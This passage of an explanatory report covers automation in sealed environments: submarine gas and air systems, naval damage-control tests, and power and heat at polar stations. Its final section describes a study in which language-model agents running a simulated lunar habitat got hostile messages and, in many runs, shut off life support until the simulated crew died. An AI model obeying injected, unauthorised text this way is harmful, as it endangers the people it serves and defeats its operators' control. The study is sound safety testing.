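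The acquittals mean that prosecutors failed to prove their case against two people. They don't establish that the software was faulty or the gas contaminated, because neither jury had to decide what caused the deaths. No one disputes that the system released gas into an occupied, sealed space when there was no fire, or that many of the people there did not start using breathing apparatus in time.

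### Two steps by one person

Under either explanation, a single error, whether a sailor's false belief or false information in a computer, was enough to make the air unbreathable. In the prosecution's version, the system prompted for confirmation, but the same person gave the command and confirmed it at the same panel.

The chance of a mistaken release is the chance of a wrong first step multiplied by the chance that someone then confirms it. Suppose the first step goes wrong once in 1,000 times. If the cause is a slip of the hand, the person might wrongly confirm it once in 100 times, reducing the risk to 1 in 100,000. If the person believes the panel is disconnected, they will confirm nearly every time, and the risk stays close to 1 in 1,000. NASA's clause on inadvertent operator action may not cover this second kind of mistake either.

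Someone else, at the central post, should therefore take the second step, and that person should be able to read a smoke or temperature sensor that the local panel cannot alter. An instant jump from 30 to 78 °C on one sensor would look suspicious if the others stayed at 30. An officer confirming an AI's recommendation would need the same kind of independent reading.

This delays the response to a real fire, and the fire may cut the cable to the central post. Romanov's exception for lost contact covers that case, but it also removes the need for a second person whenever the cable breaks. A local release after lost contact could instead require two people in different places, although a fire might leave only one of them able to act.

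### Occupancy, delay and breathing sets

An occupancy interlock would block a release while anyone was in the compartment. It would probably have saved everyone on the Nerpa, provided it could detect people lying in improvised beds. But in a real fire, one unconscious person could stop the system from protecting the other 207. The Soviet submarine Komsomolets sank after a fire in 1989, and 42 of its crew died. The interlock should therefore block automatic and local releases but let the commander override it from the central post. An AI could help by reporting who is still inside, but it should not decide by itself to sacrifice them.

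Nobody can quickly stop the gas once it is released, so a delay between the alarm and the release gives people time to leave, put on a breathing set or press an abort button. The valves should stay shut until the siren is sounding, so that a failed alarm can't leave people without warning. A frightened person might use the abort button to cancel a release that the rest of the crew needs.

A longer delay gives the fire more time to grow. Fire engineers often assume that a growing fire's heat output rises with the square of the time since it started. On that assumption, if the detector responds after one minute, the output will be 2¼ times as high after another 30 seconds and 16 times as high after another three minutes. In a sealed compartment, the fire grows more slowly as oxygen runs short, but by then the smoke may be deadly.

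Breathing sets within reach shorten the delay people need between the alarm and the gas. If someone takes four minutes to wake up, find a set and start it, and the gas poisons them in two, the alarm has to come at least two minutes before the gas. A trained person with a set beside the bunk might need only 30 seconds and could survive with no delay. The sets take up space and need inspection, and everyone aboard has to practise with them, but they don't slow the response to a fire. They should be the first safeguard, though not the only one, because a person may sleep through the alarm or have a faulty mask. In 1977, an officer on a Soviet submarine accidentally set off the gas in his compartment and survived by escaping through the hatch to the next one, but he was awake and alone, so nobody blocked his way.

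During trials, the shipyard could also have closed the supply valve to any compartment where people slept and posted someone there to watch for fire. This would have slowed the response to a real fire, but the system had already misfired once that year and the submarine was carrying nearly three times its usual number of people.

### The deaths near McMurdo Station

On 12 December 2018, two technicians flew to Mount Newall, a radio relay site in Antarctica about 60 miles from the American McMurdo Station, to service a carbon dioxide fire-suppression system. The National Science Foundation (2019), which runs the American Antarctic programme, says they had just done similar work at another site without incident. According to *Two workers die in Antarctica*, the helicopter pilot waiting to fly them back found them unconscious on the floor. One was already dead, and the other died soon afterwards.

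*No foul play suspected in deaths of two workers* (Gorman, 2018) reported that the circumstances were still unexplained two days later. A carbon dioxide release is an obvious possibility, but the workers' task doesn't prove it, because a building with a generator can also fill with carbon monoxide.

Carbon dioxide fire-suppression systems can kill people. They typically release enough gas to make up at least a third of the air in a room, a partial pressure of about 250 mmHg, or about 17 times the level that counts as an emergency on the space station. A person breathing that air can lose consciousness within about a minute.

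Maintenance also needs different safeguards from those the Nerpa needed. A confirmation prompt does not protect someone working on the pipes and cylinders. They need a valve that physically locks the gas out before they start, a portable gas meter, and a colleague outside with a breathing set. Locking out the gas leaves the space without automatic fire protection while they work. That matters little at an unoccupied relay site, but a submarine at sea would need someone standing by with an extinguisher.

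## Submarine air control and naval tests of automation with smaller crews

The gas that flooded the Nerpa acted within minutes, but most of the machinery that keeps a submarine's air breathable works slowly enough for people to supervise it. A nuclear submarine makes oxygen by electrolysis, in which an electric current splits water into oxygen and hydrogen. A crew of 130 needs about 106 kg of oxygen a day, at 0.816 kg per person. Making it takes 119 kg of water and also produces 13 kg of hydrogen, which the submarine discharges overboard.

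Traditional scrubbers remove carbon dioxide with monoethanolamine, a liquid that absorbs the gas when cool and releases it when heated. Collins Aerospace's *Submarine life support and atmospheric monitoring technology* describes a newer American unit that uses a solid amine and removes the gas 40% faster in the same space.

A catalytic burner turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and stray hydrogen into water. But according to *Catalytic Oxidation of the Submarine Atmosphere*, the refrigerants that replaced ozone-depleting ones on American submarines break down into toxic gas in the burner, so engineers were trying to run it cooler. An AI that made the burner hotter to clear carbon monoxide could therefore do harm if refrigerant was leaking.

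A central monitor measures all these gases. Collins Aerospace says the US Navy's first model was available over 99% of the time across more than five million hours of operation. At exactly 99%, a monitor would be unavailable for nearly 22 hours of a 90-day patrol. The availability figure also doesn't measure whether the readings were correct.

Watchkeepers compare the readings with exposure limits. The Royal Navy has used three limits for each substance, covering 90 days, 24 hours and 60 minutes. It also calculates an "oxygen grace time", the time a submerged submarine can go without adding oxygen before the level falls below the 90-day limit. The main protection against other poisons is to keep out materials that give them off.

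### Who adjusts the air

Analox's *Holistic Atmosphere Management System* (2015), a presentation by a maker of gas monitors, describes the existing method as manual, with an analyser measuring the air and a person adjusting the machines. The company proposed software that would vary oxygen production to hold a setpoint. Analox's *DAMS* describes monitors around the submarine that send alarms to the duty officer in the control room through the platform management system, the software that supervises the vessel's machinery. In these designs, information gathering is highly automated, but people still make most of the decisions. A supplier's presentation from 2015 is weak evidence about newer submarines, which may have more automatic controls.

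Manual adjustment is workable because the air changes slowly, as in the earlier example of a stopped scrubber. Automatic oxygen control would also leave a fair amount of time to catch errors. If a faulty sensor made the software produce twice as much oxygen as the crew used, with the same 22.5 cubic metres of air per person as in that example, the level would rise from 21% to about 23% in a day. That is enough to make fires burn harder, but a second sensor would reveal the error long before then.

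### The oxygen candle on HMS Tireless

American nuclear submarines also carry emergency equipment for supplying oxygen, removing carbon dioxide and analysing the air. *Emergency Atmosphere Control; Design and Operational Experience* (2005) explains that designers don't usually back up this equipment because it is already the backup. It therefore has to work, but it can also kill people, as an accident on a British submarine showed.

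On 21 March 2007, sailors aboard HMS Tireless lit an oxygen candle in a routine drill under the Arctic ice, and it exploded. The candle was a steel canister containing a brick of sodium chlorate and iron powder. NASA's *Investigation, Analysis, and Testing of Self-contained Oxygen Generators* (2008) explains that the user strikes a pin by hand, which fires a small cartridge into the top of the brick. The iron burns, and the heat breaks the chlorate down into salt and oxygen. A candle normally releases about 2,600 litres of oxygen in an hour, but within seconds this one was producing gas faster than its vents and two pressure relief devices could release it.

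The explosion killed Anthony Huntrod and Paul McCann and injured a third sailor. The Birmingham Mail reported that Huntrod died of his injuries and McCann of carbon monoxide poisoning, and that rescuers could not reach them because the blast had buckled the hatches.

The board of inquiry blamed a faulty candle but did not determine exactly why it exploded, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MoD publishes HMS Tireless board of inquiry* (2008). The Independent reports that oil contamination was the probable cause, and that the inquiry found failures in how the ministry bought, moved and stored the candles. The coroner was more definite, finding that "systematic failures led to the contamination and damage" of the candles, which caused the explosion (Booler, 2009, *MoD's 'complacency' led to sub deaths*).

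NASA, which was considering a nearly identical candle for spacecraft, tried to recreate the accident by adding oil to candles with known cracks. A candle with 25 ml of oil threw out a little hot material, and one with 50 ml burst and produced a fireball. The tests are good evidence that oil in a cracked candle can cause such an explosion, but they can't prove that the candle on the Tireless contained oil.

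According to Ainsworth's *Written ministerial statement* (2008), the ministry had judged this type of candle substantially safer than the one it replaced. That may have been true of clean, undamaged candles. No controller on board could have made a contaminated one safe, so careful storage and inspection would have helped more than better automation.

A crew that depended on candles would also have to light a lot of them. Each provides about 3.5 kg of oxygen, so 130 people would need 30 a day, or one every 48 minutes. If one candle in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of lighting at least one bad candle in three days would be

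1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 8.6%

This assumes that the faults are independent. Candles stored together may all have been near the same oil, in which case most crews would be safer than this and a few would be in much greater danger.

### What may have happened on submarine 361

On 25 April 2003, Chinese fishermen saw a periscope drifting above the water, according to The National Interest's *A Chinese Submarine Crew Lost All Oxygen and Suffocated to Death*. It belonged to the diesel-electric submarine 361. 19FortyFive reports that the navy boarded the submarine the next day and found all 70 people aboard dead at their stations.

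China first blamed the deaths aboard Submarine 361 on mechanical problems and later on how officers had directed the vessel. Stockwin (2003), in *No Glasnost Yet for the Victims of Submarine 361*, notes that neither statement explains how everyone died and expects the findings to remain secret. A Hong Kong newspaper reported that those aboard had suffocated, and the South China Morning Post's *Suffocation killed 70 on sub, says report* adds that an explosion seemed unlikely.

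The leading explanation is that the diesel engines used air from inside the submarine. A submarine just below the surface can run its diesels on air drawn through a snorkel, a tube with a valve that closes automatically to keep out water. If the valve closes and an engine keeps running, it draws on the air inside the submarine instead. 19FortyFive relays a press account of this kind, and *Undersea Dragons* also gives a failed intake valve as the most likely cause.

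Stockwin asks whether the crew could really have lost its air too quickly to stop the engine. A rough calculation suggests that it could. An engine that takes in a volume *Q* of air each second from a sealed space of volume *V* lowers the pressure according to

p = p₀·e^(−Qt/V)

If a submarine held 600 cubic metres of free air and its engines drew in 3 cubic metres a second, which are plausible but invented figures, the pressure would halve in about two minutes. In under five minutes it would fall to a quarter, similar to the pressure at the height where airliners fly. Real engines would lose power as the air thinned, so the later part of the drop would take longer. But the crew would have felt the change in their ears almost at once, and the theory does not yet explain why nobody shut the engines down.

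The main rival theory is that seawater mixed with battery acid and released chlorine. Stockwin finds this less convincing because chlorine has a strong smell and hurts the lungs. The crew would have reached for breathing sets or struggled, and would probably not have died at their posts. The engine theory is stronger, but the cause remains unproven.

If this account is right, the valve kept out the sea as intended but created another danger by doing so. The remedy is a simple interlock with its own pressure sensor that stops the engine when the valve closes or the cabin pressure drops.

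### Fires and broken pipes on the Shadwell

The US Navy has tested how far automation can replace people after serious damage to a ship. Researchers in its Damage Control – Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM) programme set fires aboard the former USS Shadwell in Mobile, Alabama, in 1998, 2000 and 2001. They fitted out the ship's forward part to resemble a destroyer (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003, *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report*).

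Sensors measured temperature, smoke, gases and water pressure, and showed whether doors were shut. Supervisory software used the readings to map the damage. In 2001 it could also turn on a fine water mist and close valves around a break in the fire main, the pipe that supplies the hoses. Some of these valves had their own pressure sensors and processors and could isolate a break without the central software. For other jobs, such as sending a team to fight a fire, the software only made recommendations. The officer in charge could override it.

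The main tests simulated a missile hit. The researchers opened holes between decks, lit fuel sprays and stacks of wood, and in most tests broke the fire main. They also fed the software false data, replacing some readings with an impossible value and multiplying others by random numbers. The table gives average times, except for the time to locate the damage in 2001, which is given as a range.

| Task | 1998: existing equipment | 2000: software informs, people give the commands | 2001: software also acts |
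|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the damaged area | 18 min | 3 s | 5 to 21 s |
| Position people with hoses to stop fire spreading sideways | 13 min | 6 min 15 s | 4 min 48 s |
| Ready the mist to stop it spreading sideways | No mist system | 1 min 48 s | 25 s |
| Isolate the broken fire main | 13 min 15 s | 1 min 48 s | 1 min 22 s |
| Put out the fires in the damaged area | 62 min | 40 min | 37 min |

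Most of the improvement came in 2000, before the software could act by itself. Better information and valves that people could operate remotely cut the time to put out the fires by 22 minutes, and automatic action cut it by another three minutes. The gains are probably larger than these figures, because the later fires were bigger, covering 200 square metres compared with 113 in 1998. In 1998 the crews could not always stop the fire spreading sideways. In 2001 some small fires still started in neighbouring compartments, but the mist generally controlled them until people arrived.

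In *Recoverability Effectiveness by In-situ Automation of Distributed System Designs*, Sajdak and Skahen report that isolating the fire main in 1998 took over 20 minutes, longer than the navy's figure. A firefighter's air lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so by their account the first team had to leave before it had done much to stop the fire. Even by the navy's figure, the team would have used roughly half its air before the hoses had reliable pressure.

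A destroyer of this type assigns 105 people to damage control. Williams and colleagues conclude that 45 would be enough with automation, but the case for this is much weaker than the case for the faster response times. The 1998 tests had already supported a cut to 70 through reorganisation alone, which accounts for 35 of the 60 posts removed. The final tests used only 24 of the 45 people, assuming that the rest could deal with a second emergency elsewhere. They also assumed that the missile killed nobody in the damage control teams.

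### What the software got wrong

In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the mist in one living space and lit bedding there. The software sent the command to turn on the mist, but no water came out. It had no sensor to confirm the flow, and smoke blocked the camera's view of the room. The temperature reached nearly 300 °C. Investigators on foot found the fire, and the officer had people with hoses contain it. The report is inconsistent about when the officer realised that the mist had failed. NASA's water recovery software would have been better protected against such a failure, because it waited for a position sensor to confirm that a valve had moved.

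Electrical interference caused three false fire alarms during the missile tests. After one of them, the software switched the mist in a compartment with no fire to firefighting mode. The officer checked the camera and switched the mist back. The software also locked up in some tests.

In five tests with small fires, the researchers tried a new detector that used a neural network to combine readings from several sensors. Toasting Pop-Tarts and diesel exhaust did not set it off, but grinding and welding did, as they did the ordinary detectors. A camera showed that the grinding was harmless. During the welding, the picture arrived too late, and a team went out unnecessarily. The new detector usually detected real fires sooner, but when a cable smouldered in an equipment room, an ordinary smoke detector went off more than nine minutes earlier.

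### From a destroyer to a submarine

The quick mapping of damage should carry over to a submarine, because sensors can search several smoky compartments faster than people can. Fast isolation of a broken pipe would be even more valuable. Seawater enters through a hole of area *A* at depth *h* at a rate of about

Q = 0.6·A·√(2gh)

At 300 metres, a 5 cm hole lets in about 93 kg of water a second. About 7½ tonnes would enter during the average isolation time from 2001, and about 74 tonnes during the 1998 time, ignoring any rise in air pressure inside.

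Smoke control methods from surface ships carry over poorly to submarines. The Shadwell's fans could clear smoke from its passageways by blowing it outside, and a destroyer's crew can go on deck for air. A submerged submarine can't vent smoke until it surfaces, and everyone aboard may need a mask while some of the crew fight the fire. Automatic ventilation would need different rules on a submarine, since moving smoke out of one compartment could push it into the next.

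### Project 705 and the limits of a small crew

Soviet designers tried a much larger crew reduction with the Project 705 submarines, which NATO called the Alfa class. In about 1960, they planned for a crew of 12. The Naval Submarine League's *Alfa Class* reports that the number grew to 18, then 27 and finally 31. After trials of a prototype, the navy added three people to patrol the compartments and one for the torpedo room, although cameras already covered the unmanned spaces and torpedo loading was automatic.

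The crew ran the submarine from a single control room. An engineer there could watch the other compartments on television, seal the hatches between them and operate the automatic damage control systems. This kept people away from danger but did not help them repair machinery.

Army Recognition's *Russian Navy Looking at Ways to Reduce the Crew Size* (2016), which reprints a TASS report, lists the drawbacks: the equipment was hard to reach, spare parts were short, the crew was too small to maintain the submarine at sea, and the electronics became less reliable with age. It also says the automation made no provision for controlling the systems in an emergency. This seems to conflict with the damage control console, but it may mean that the crew could not run the equipment when the automation failed.

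The Shadwell tests indicate how stretched such a crew would be. Twenty-four people dealt with one simulated missile hit, which would leave seven of a Project 705 crew of 31 to run the submarine and treat the injured. A six-person team easily handled small fires on the Shadwell, but six people are still about a fifth of the crew, and some of the others would have to stay at their controls.

More automation doesn't always lead to smaller crews. The same TASS report gives the ideal crew of Russia's newer, highly automated Yasen class as 64 and the actual crew as 93. A staffing plan for a four-person habitat that counts only the work software takes over would miss the work of repairing the valves, sensors and computers the software needs. A crew that rarely operates the plant by hand may also lose the skill to do so.

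### Surfacing, breathing sets and rescue

A submarine crew's best escape from bad air is usually to surface and open the hatches. Bellona (2007) reports that the Tireless surfaced through Arctic ice and that the injured sailor went to hospital in Anchorage. Thicker ice, or flooding that made the submarine too heavy to rise, could have kept it from surfacing.

A crew also has to be conscious to surface. If the engine theory is right, the people on submarine 361 died within metres of fresh air. Software could surface the vessel when nobody answered an alarm, but the vessel might then hit ice or a ship, or reveal its position to an enemy. The commander would have to decide before each voyage, or each passage under ice, whether to allow automatic surfacing.

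Breathing sets give people time to fight a fire or reach a clean compartment. Portable ones run out quickly, so they are little use to a crew stuck on the seabed. Project 705 had an escape chamber that could carry everyone aboard to the surface, provided they could reach it. Soviet crews tested it from the submarine's 400-metre test depth.

Otherwise, survivors have to wait for a rescue vehicle that can attach to a hatch. Analox's *Emergency Atmosphere Monitoring* describes the gas sensors and oxygen controls on NATO's vehicle. Rescue is possible only if the hull has withstood the pressure, someone finds the submarine, and the hatch still works.

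Suppose 25 survivors wait three days in 300 cubic metres of air. With no scrubbing, carbon dioxide would climb from 3 to 20 mmHg, the top of the space station's emergency band, in about 12 hours. Analox's *How do you breath onboard submarine* notes that lithium hydroxide can absorb carbon dioxide without electricity. At normal breathing rates, the survivors would need at least 85 kg of lithium hydroxide, plus 18 oxygen candles of the kind carried on the Tireless. People lying still would need less. These supplies would have to be in the survivors' compartment, and the survivors would have to know how to use them without a computer's help.

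## Automated power and heat at polar stations in winter

A submarine crew with bad air can usually surface, but people wintering at an inland Antarctic station would soon freeze outside. They need power for water as well as heat. As The Conversation's *Building a telescope in the coldest place on Earth* points out, people who can't melt snow may die of thirst before the cold kills them.

Winter can also make evacuation impossible. Russia's Vostok station is on the high ice sheet, 1,350 km from the base that supplies it. Russia's polar research institute, AARI (2017), reports temperatures below −55 °C there from 25 February to 12 November, when neither aircraft nor tractors can normally reach it. By contrast, the technicians who died near McMurdo in December 2018 had a helicopter waiting.

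A building without heating cools roughly according to

T = T_out + (T_in − T_out)·e^(−t/τ)

where τ measures how well it holds its heat. If τ were 48 hours, which is an invented but plausible figure, rooms at 20 °C would reach freezing point after about 15 hours with −55 °C outside, and after 12 hours at −70 °C. Water pipes along the outer walls would freeze sooner. The crew therefore has hours to restore the heat, and months to wait if it can't.

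### Rationing power at Princess Elisabeth

Software rations electricity at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station. COMNAP's *Antarctic Station Catalogue* (2017) lists the station as open only from November to February, so people live with the rationing in summer, when the sun stays up for about 100 days. Sun and wind supply nearly all the power. According to pv magazine (2023), the batteries hold 260 usable kilowatt-hours and the station draws 10 to 20 kW, so the batteries could power it for 13 to 26 hours if both sources failed. The station also has a backup generator.

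The station must ration power because its equipment could draw ten times what the station produces. Sven Kerremans, who led the design of the grid, told the International Polar Foundation in a 2009 interview that ordinary systems cope with a ratio of three to one because people rarely switch everything on at once. His team wrote an algorithm that accepts or rejects each device according to its priority, the time of day, and the power available.

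An occupant who wants electricity presses a switch beside the socket. If the central computer finds enough power for a request of that priority, a light turns green. Otherwise the light stays red and the person has to wait, according to the International Polar Foundation's *Micro Smart Grid*.

The system puts safety first, then running the station, then science, and finally entertainment, which is the first thing it refuses. ZME Science gives a more specific list, with fire alarms, surgery, the commander's office and the satellite link at the top, food and water next, and computers and lights last. Putting lights last makes sense in continuous daylight but would be a poor choice for a winter crew. Heating is not on the list because the building is insulated well enough to need no conventional heating. Most stations would have to put it near the top.

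Kerremans found it difficult to decide how much energy to hold back. One simple rule would be to accept a request for power ℓ lasting a time t only if

B + (P − D − ℓ)·t ≥ R

where B is the energy in the batteries, P the current production, D the existing demand, and R the reserve that a request of that priority may not touch. Suppose the batteries hold 120 kWh, production is 8 kW and demand is 12 kW. A 2 kW machine running for two hours would leave 108 kWh. If the reserve were 110 kWh for laundry and 60 for science, the computer would refuse a washing machine and accept a laboratory instrument that used exactly as much power.

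There seem to be no reports of a serious failure of the rationing, and the station has a second controller in case the main one breaks. In the 2021–22 season, staff never needed the generator to recharge the batteries, according to the International Polar Foundation's *Ready to Leave!!* (2022). But rationing can't increase the power supply, so when too little power came in between midnight and 7 a.m., engineers added 44 east-facing solar panels.

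### Whose priorities the software carries out

The foundation and its engineers chose the ranking. The algorithm can reassess requests in a fire or medical emergency, and staff in Belgium can operate the station by satellite. The foundation doesn't explain who may change the ranking or whether the commander can override a red light, which would matter if a doctor needed a socket in a room that the designers had classed as recreational.

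The red light also comes with no explanation. At Vostok in 1981, the head of the power plant, Mikhail Shevlyakov, rationed electricity himself. He recalls in the Russian journal *На русских просторах* ("In Russian Expanses") that the station's chief ordered him to start a third generator because the science building was cold. Shevlyakov refused because the fuel would run out. When the chief didn't believe him, Shevlyakov went through the consumption figures with him. He started the generator only when the tractors bringing more fuel came into sight. Occupants can argue with a calculation like that, and might spot a mistake in it.

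A dispute over the Princess Elisabeth station showed how unclear it can become who has authority over a station's software. The foundation gave the station to the Belgian state in 2010 on condition that it remain the operator. The two sides later fell out, and a Brussels court barred the foundation from visiting. The foundation also lost permission to use the satellite system for remote operation, according to ExplorersWeb's *Polar explorer banned from Antarctic base*. The government chose a private company to run the station.

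Belgium's highest administrative court then annulled a government decision to send a maintenance team without the foundation's permission, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Belgian Supreme Court cancels again government decision on polar station in Antarctica*. In November 2016 the foundation's president, Alain Hubert, arrived with a team that found enough snow on the roofs to threaten a collapse and couldn't find the keys to some vehicles. The Brussels Times' *Dangerous arrival to Belgian polar station in Antarctica amid legal dispute* (2016) reports that the minister's staff said Hubert had no mandate, while the foundation said the courts had confirmed it as operator. The two sides eventually signed a new agreement.

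Neither side seems to have used the power system against the other. But the controller cannot tell who the lawful operator is. It carries out commands from whoever has the access codes and the satellite link, and people in the building might notice only that more of their requests were being refused. The occupants should be able to disconnect remote control, and no remote command should be able to cut the power to alarms, water or medical equipment.

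An automated power system's objective matters as well as its operator. *Fuel savings in remote Antarctic microgrids through energy management* (Saner and Skarvelis-Kazakos, 2023) proposes a scheme for South Africa's SANAE IV station that would choose the best combination of generators and adjust demand to save fuel. A program designed only to save fuel would tend to run as few generators as possible, leaving none ready to take over immediately if one stopped.

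Schneider Electric, which programmed Princess Elisabeth's controller, is now promoting a similar system for Andromeda, a planned polar observatory. Maineri (2026), in *Resilient and Sustainable Energy Management & Automation Solutions (Antarctica Proof)*, describes a single system that would control everything in the station and expects such products to develop towards an "AI-supported advisor". Such an advisor could make rationing easier to live with by explaining why power was refused and predicting when it will be available. If it also adjusted the ranking, someone at the station would need to approve the changes.

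### Nineteen hours without heat at Halley VI

On 30 July 2014, coolant leaked from the main heating pipe at Britain's Halley VI station. The generators overheated and shut down, leaving 13 people without electricity or heating for 19 hours. During that time the station recorded its lowest temperature ever, −55.4 °C, according to Gizmodo's *The Power Went Out at This Antarctic Research Station*. The sun had not yet risen after the polar night.

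A leak in the heating system stopped the generators, evidently because they depended on the same coolant, so a second generator on the same circuit would not have helped. Using an engine's waste heat to warm buildings saves a lot of fuel, but it also means one broken pipe can cut off both power and heat.

Z-Fids' *The Great Power Down* (2014), a page on a website about Halley, reproduces the British Antarctic Survey's statements about the failure. The crew worked round the clock to restore the power and some of the heating. The pipe was beyond repair, so they drained the system. They kept the electrical load steady while they tested and restored the station's other systems. They also prepared outbuildings in case the power failed again. The satellite link worked throughout, so staff in Cambridge could advise them. Nearly six weeks after the failure, the station's chef wrote that the rest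 of the base was still "babysitting generators 24/7".

To heat the living quarters, the crew gave up most of the science they had come to do. They left the atmospheric instruments off but continued the weather observations needed for forecasting. Princess Elisabeth's ranking also puts science below safety, but a program that treated all science as one category would have switched off the weather instruments too, unless its designers had thought to exempt them.

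### Running Halley with nobody there

Cracks in the ice shelf under Halley later led the British Antarctic Survey to stop keeping staff there in winter. In January 2019, engineers started a small gas turbine in a temperature-controlled container to power the instruments. BBGA's *Engineers successfully automate science from remote Antarctic station* reports that the turbine could produce 30 kW but ran at about 9 kW, and that staff could control it from Cambridge. The last people left on 25 February. The Survey's *Engineers automate science from remote Antarctic station* (2019) reports that in June the system was still collecting data on climate, ozone and space weather, at temperatures below −40 °C.

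Running an unstaffed station is an easier control problem than keeping 13 people warm. Only the container and the instruments need heat, and nobody is there to need water or use appliances. Above all, shutting the system off is safe for the people involved, who are in Cambridge. Princess Elisabeth's staff also simplify their station before they leave for the winter. The International Polar Foundation's *Switching the Princess to Winter Mode* describes them shutting down the snow melter and draining the water treatment system. The empty station then runs mainly on wind, and DW's *Spring sun triggers Antarctic smart grid* (2012) describes its solar equipment starting up again in July, months before anyone returned.

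Repair is harder, though, as it would be in an empty space habitat. AWACA (2026), a French project with an unattended power module in Antarctica, reports that its engineers had to anticipate every failure, and that a single one could jeopardise a season of measurements. At Halley in 2014, people dealt with a failure that had disabled both main systems. The turbine's success is therefore good evidence that automation can keep instruments running, but weak evidence that it could replace a winter crew's engineers.

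### The fire at Vostok

Early on 12 April 1982, fire broke out in the annexe of Vostok's power plant. Some accounts, including Meduza's *Trouble at the Vostok Station* (2020), attribute the fire to a short circuit. Shevlyakov, who had handed over the plant that January and later collected the crew's testimony, considers the cause unknown. The fire hose was inside the plant, and smoke drove back the men who tried to reach it. The plant's new head, Aleksei Karpenko, shut down the generators and died a metre from the door.

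The fire destroyed the generators and the batteries for starting other engines. It was about −70 °C outside. The survivors (20 according to AARI, 19 according to The Conversation) drained the heating pipes so that they wouldn't burst, and gathered in the mess room.

The crew at Vostok got electricity back from an engine kept ready to protect the station's ice drilling. The previous winter, a backup generator had stopped during a changeover, cutting the power for two minutes while a drill was 1,600 metres down. Another 10 to 15 minutes without power might have frozen the drill into the ice and wasted years of work. Shevlyakov and the drillers therefore prepared this separate engine at the drilling rig, where it could start within a couple of minutes. It was rated at 16 kW but produced about 12 kW in Vostok's thin air.

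According to Shevlyakov's account, the engine had no cooling circuit after the fire because it had shared the main plant's. Drilling team head Boris Moiseev and mechanic Sergei Kuznetsov connected the engine to an empty barrel, which they could cool with snow. The crew thawed a frozen coil of cable with torches and ran it to the radio building. At 2 p.m. they made contact with the outside world. Just after the first message, a rusty clamp on the fuel hose broke and the engine stopped. Kuznetsov replaced the clamp with wire.

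The crew kept warm with stoves that burned dripping diesel fuel and needed no electricity. They found some on the station and made others from gas cylinders. Gateway to Russia's *How do Russians survive in extreme polar conditions?* reports 25 to 30 °C beside a stove and 0 °C two metres away. The crew slept in three-tier bunks and swapped places because the top was too hot and the bottom too cold. Someone always watched the stoves, because the crew could not have survived another fire. They made candles from paraffin and asbestos cord, and melted snow in a barrel with an electric heating element.

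The crew also had help from Leningrad. Shevlyakov remembered two spare generators at the station's dump, and the polar institute radioed this to Vostok. To fetch one, the crew heated a tractor for a whole day and started it with compressed gas. The tractor stalled 15 metres short of the rig, so they put a tent over the generator and ran it there. A tractor train brought new generators after 227 days.

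### What repair by hand needs

The most useful spares at Vostok were outside the power plant. The crew lost the hose and the starting batteries, which were inside. A backup engine should therefore have its own cooling and be in a separate building, along with its fuel and whatever starts it.

Spares also have to be in working order. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that South Africa's base on Marion Island, in the sub-Antarctic, was down to one of its three generators in April 2025 while it waited for a relief ship. When Princess Elisabeth's batteries wore out, 192 replacements came by ship and then 240 km by tractor, according to International Polar Foundation's *Busy Weeks Ahead as End of Season Approaches*. That journey is routine in summer, but a winter crew can use only what is already on the station.

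Simple machines give people more ways to improvise. Kuznetsov could replace a clamp with wire because the engine needed only a fuel supply that didn't leak. If an engine's electronic controller shuts it down whenever a sensor is missing, a barrel of snow won't be enough to get it running. The crew also needs a way to bypass that protection, like the jumper cables the space station's crew used in 2007.

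A station that rations power by software also needs a plan for software failure, because two identical controllers could fail together. If every socket then switched on, demand could overwhelm the grid, and if every socket switched off, the station might lose its alarms and radio. A better arrangement would keep the alarms, the radio, the snow melter and one heated room powered, and let people switch everything else by hand. They would need a printed list of how much power each machine uses to do the rationing themselves.

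## Language-model agents running a simulated lunar habitat

A polar station's power controller follows a ranking that people wrote in advance, whereas a language model reads reports and instructions in ordinary language and decides each time what to do. Anyone who can add text to what the model reads may therefore be able to influence how it runs the plant. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, tested this danger using language-model agents, meaning models that act through software tools. The agents were instructed to keep four people alive in a simulated lunar habitat, and later received hostile messages containing arguments that this duty did not apply. In 35 runs, the agent kept life support off until the whole simulated crew had died.

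An AI controller can fail its crew in three ways. In this one, it assesses conditions in the cabin correctly but follows an order from someone with no authority to give it.

### The habitat and the agent's job

Habdank modified BioSim, the simulator that NASA's researchers had used for some of their learned controllers. Kortenkamp and Bell explain in *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research* (2003) that BioSim models processes rather than individual valves and pumps. A water processor, for example, takes in dirty water and power and produces clean water. A controller reads noisy sensors and sets how much power each machine gets. Kortenkamp and Bell proposed judging controllers by how long and how well the crew could work. Habdank instead examined the agents' commands and whether the crew survived.

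The simulated habitat had five compartments of 18 cubic metres each, or 90 cubic metres for four people, the same as in the earlier example of a stopped scrubber. If all carbon dioxide removal stopped, the partial pressure of the gas would therefore rise by about 3 mmHg every four hours.

Each run began with a day of the plant operating without the agent. The agent then worked up to 24 watches, four hours apart, for a total of up to 120 hours. In each watch it could check the equipment, the air in every compartment, and the crew's location and condition. It could also change flow and power settings, and it had to read a communications channel. For the first six watches the channel carried only truthful data. From the seventh, a hostile message followed the data. The attacker could not operate machines or alter sensors, so the agent could always see what was happening to the crew.

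Habdank counted a shutdown whenever an agent cut the power to zero on either of the two carbon dioxide removers or on the oxygen generator. A shutdown was not always fatal, because one remover might still be running and the agent could restore power in any later watch.

Habdank recorded 893 runs with eleven models and kept 720 after an automated review for technical faults. The reviewer was a Grok 4.7 model, one of the models under test, and no person validated its decisions. This probably made little difference. Only 31 of the 173 excluded runs had received hostile messages, and putting them back would add six shutdowns, five of them by GPT-5.6.

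### Shutdowns and deaths

No agent shut down life support in the 38 full-length runs without hostile messages. This is good evidence that the messages caused the shutdowns, but weak evidence that the agents are reliable when nobody attacks them. The 38 runs cover 152 days of operation, and at 95% confidence the true shutdown rate could be as high as about 9% per run. Even at 1% per four-day run, the chance of at least one shutdown during an 879-day Mars mission would be almost 90%.

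The agent's instructions described the channel carrying the hostile messages in one of four ways: as a trusted channel carrying the agent's own assignment, as a peer channel carrying messages from a colleague, as an untrusted channel carrying unverified text that was explicitly not an order, or as a channel whose status the agent had to judge for itself. The table leaves out the runs with the fourth description and some of the GPT-5.6 results.

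| Model | Channel | Runs with a shutdown | Still shut down at the end | Whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Trusted | 15 of 15 | 15 | 14 |
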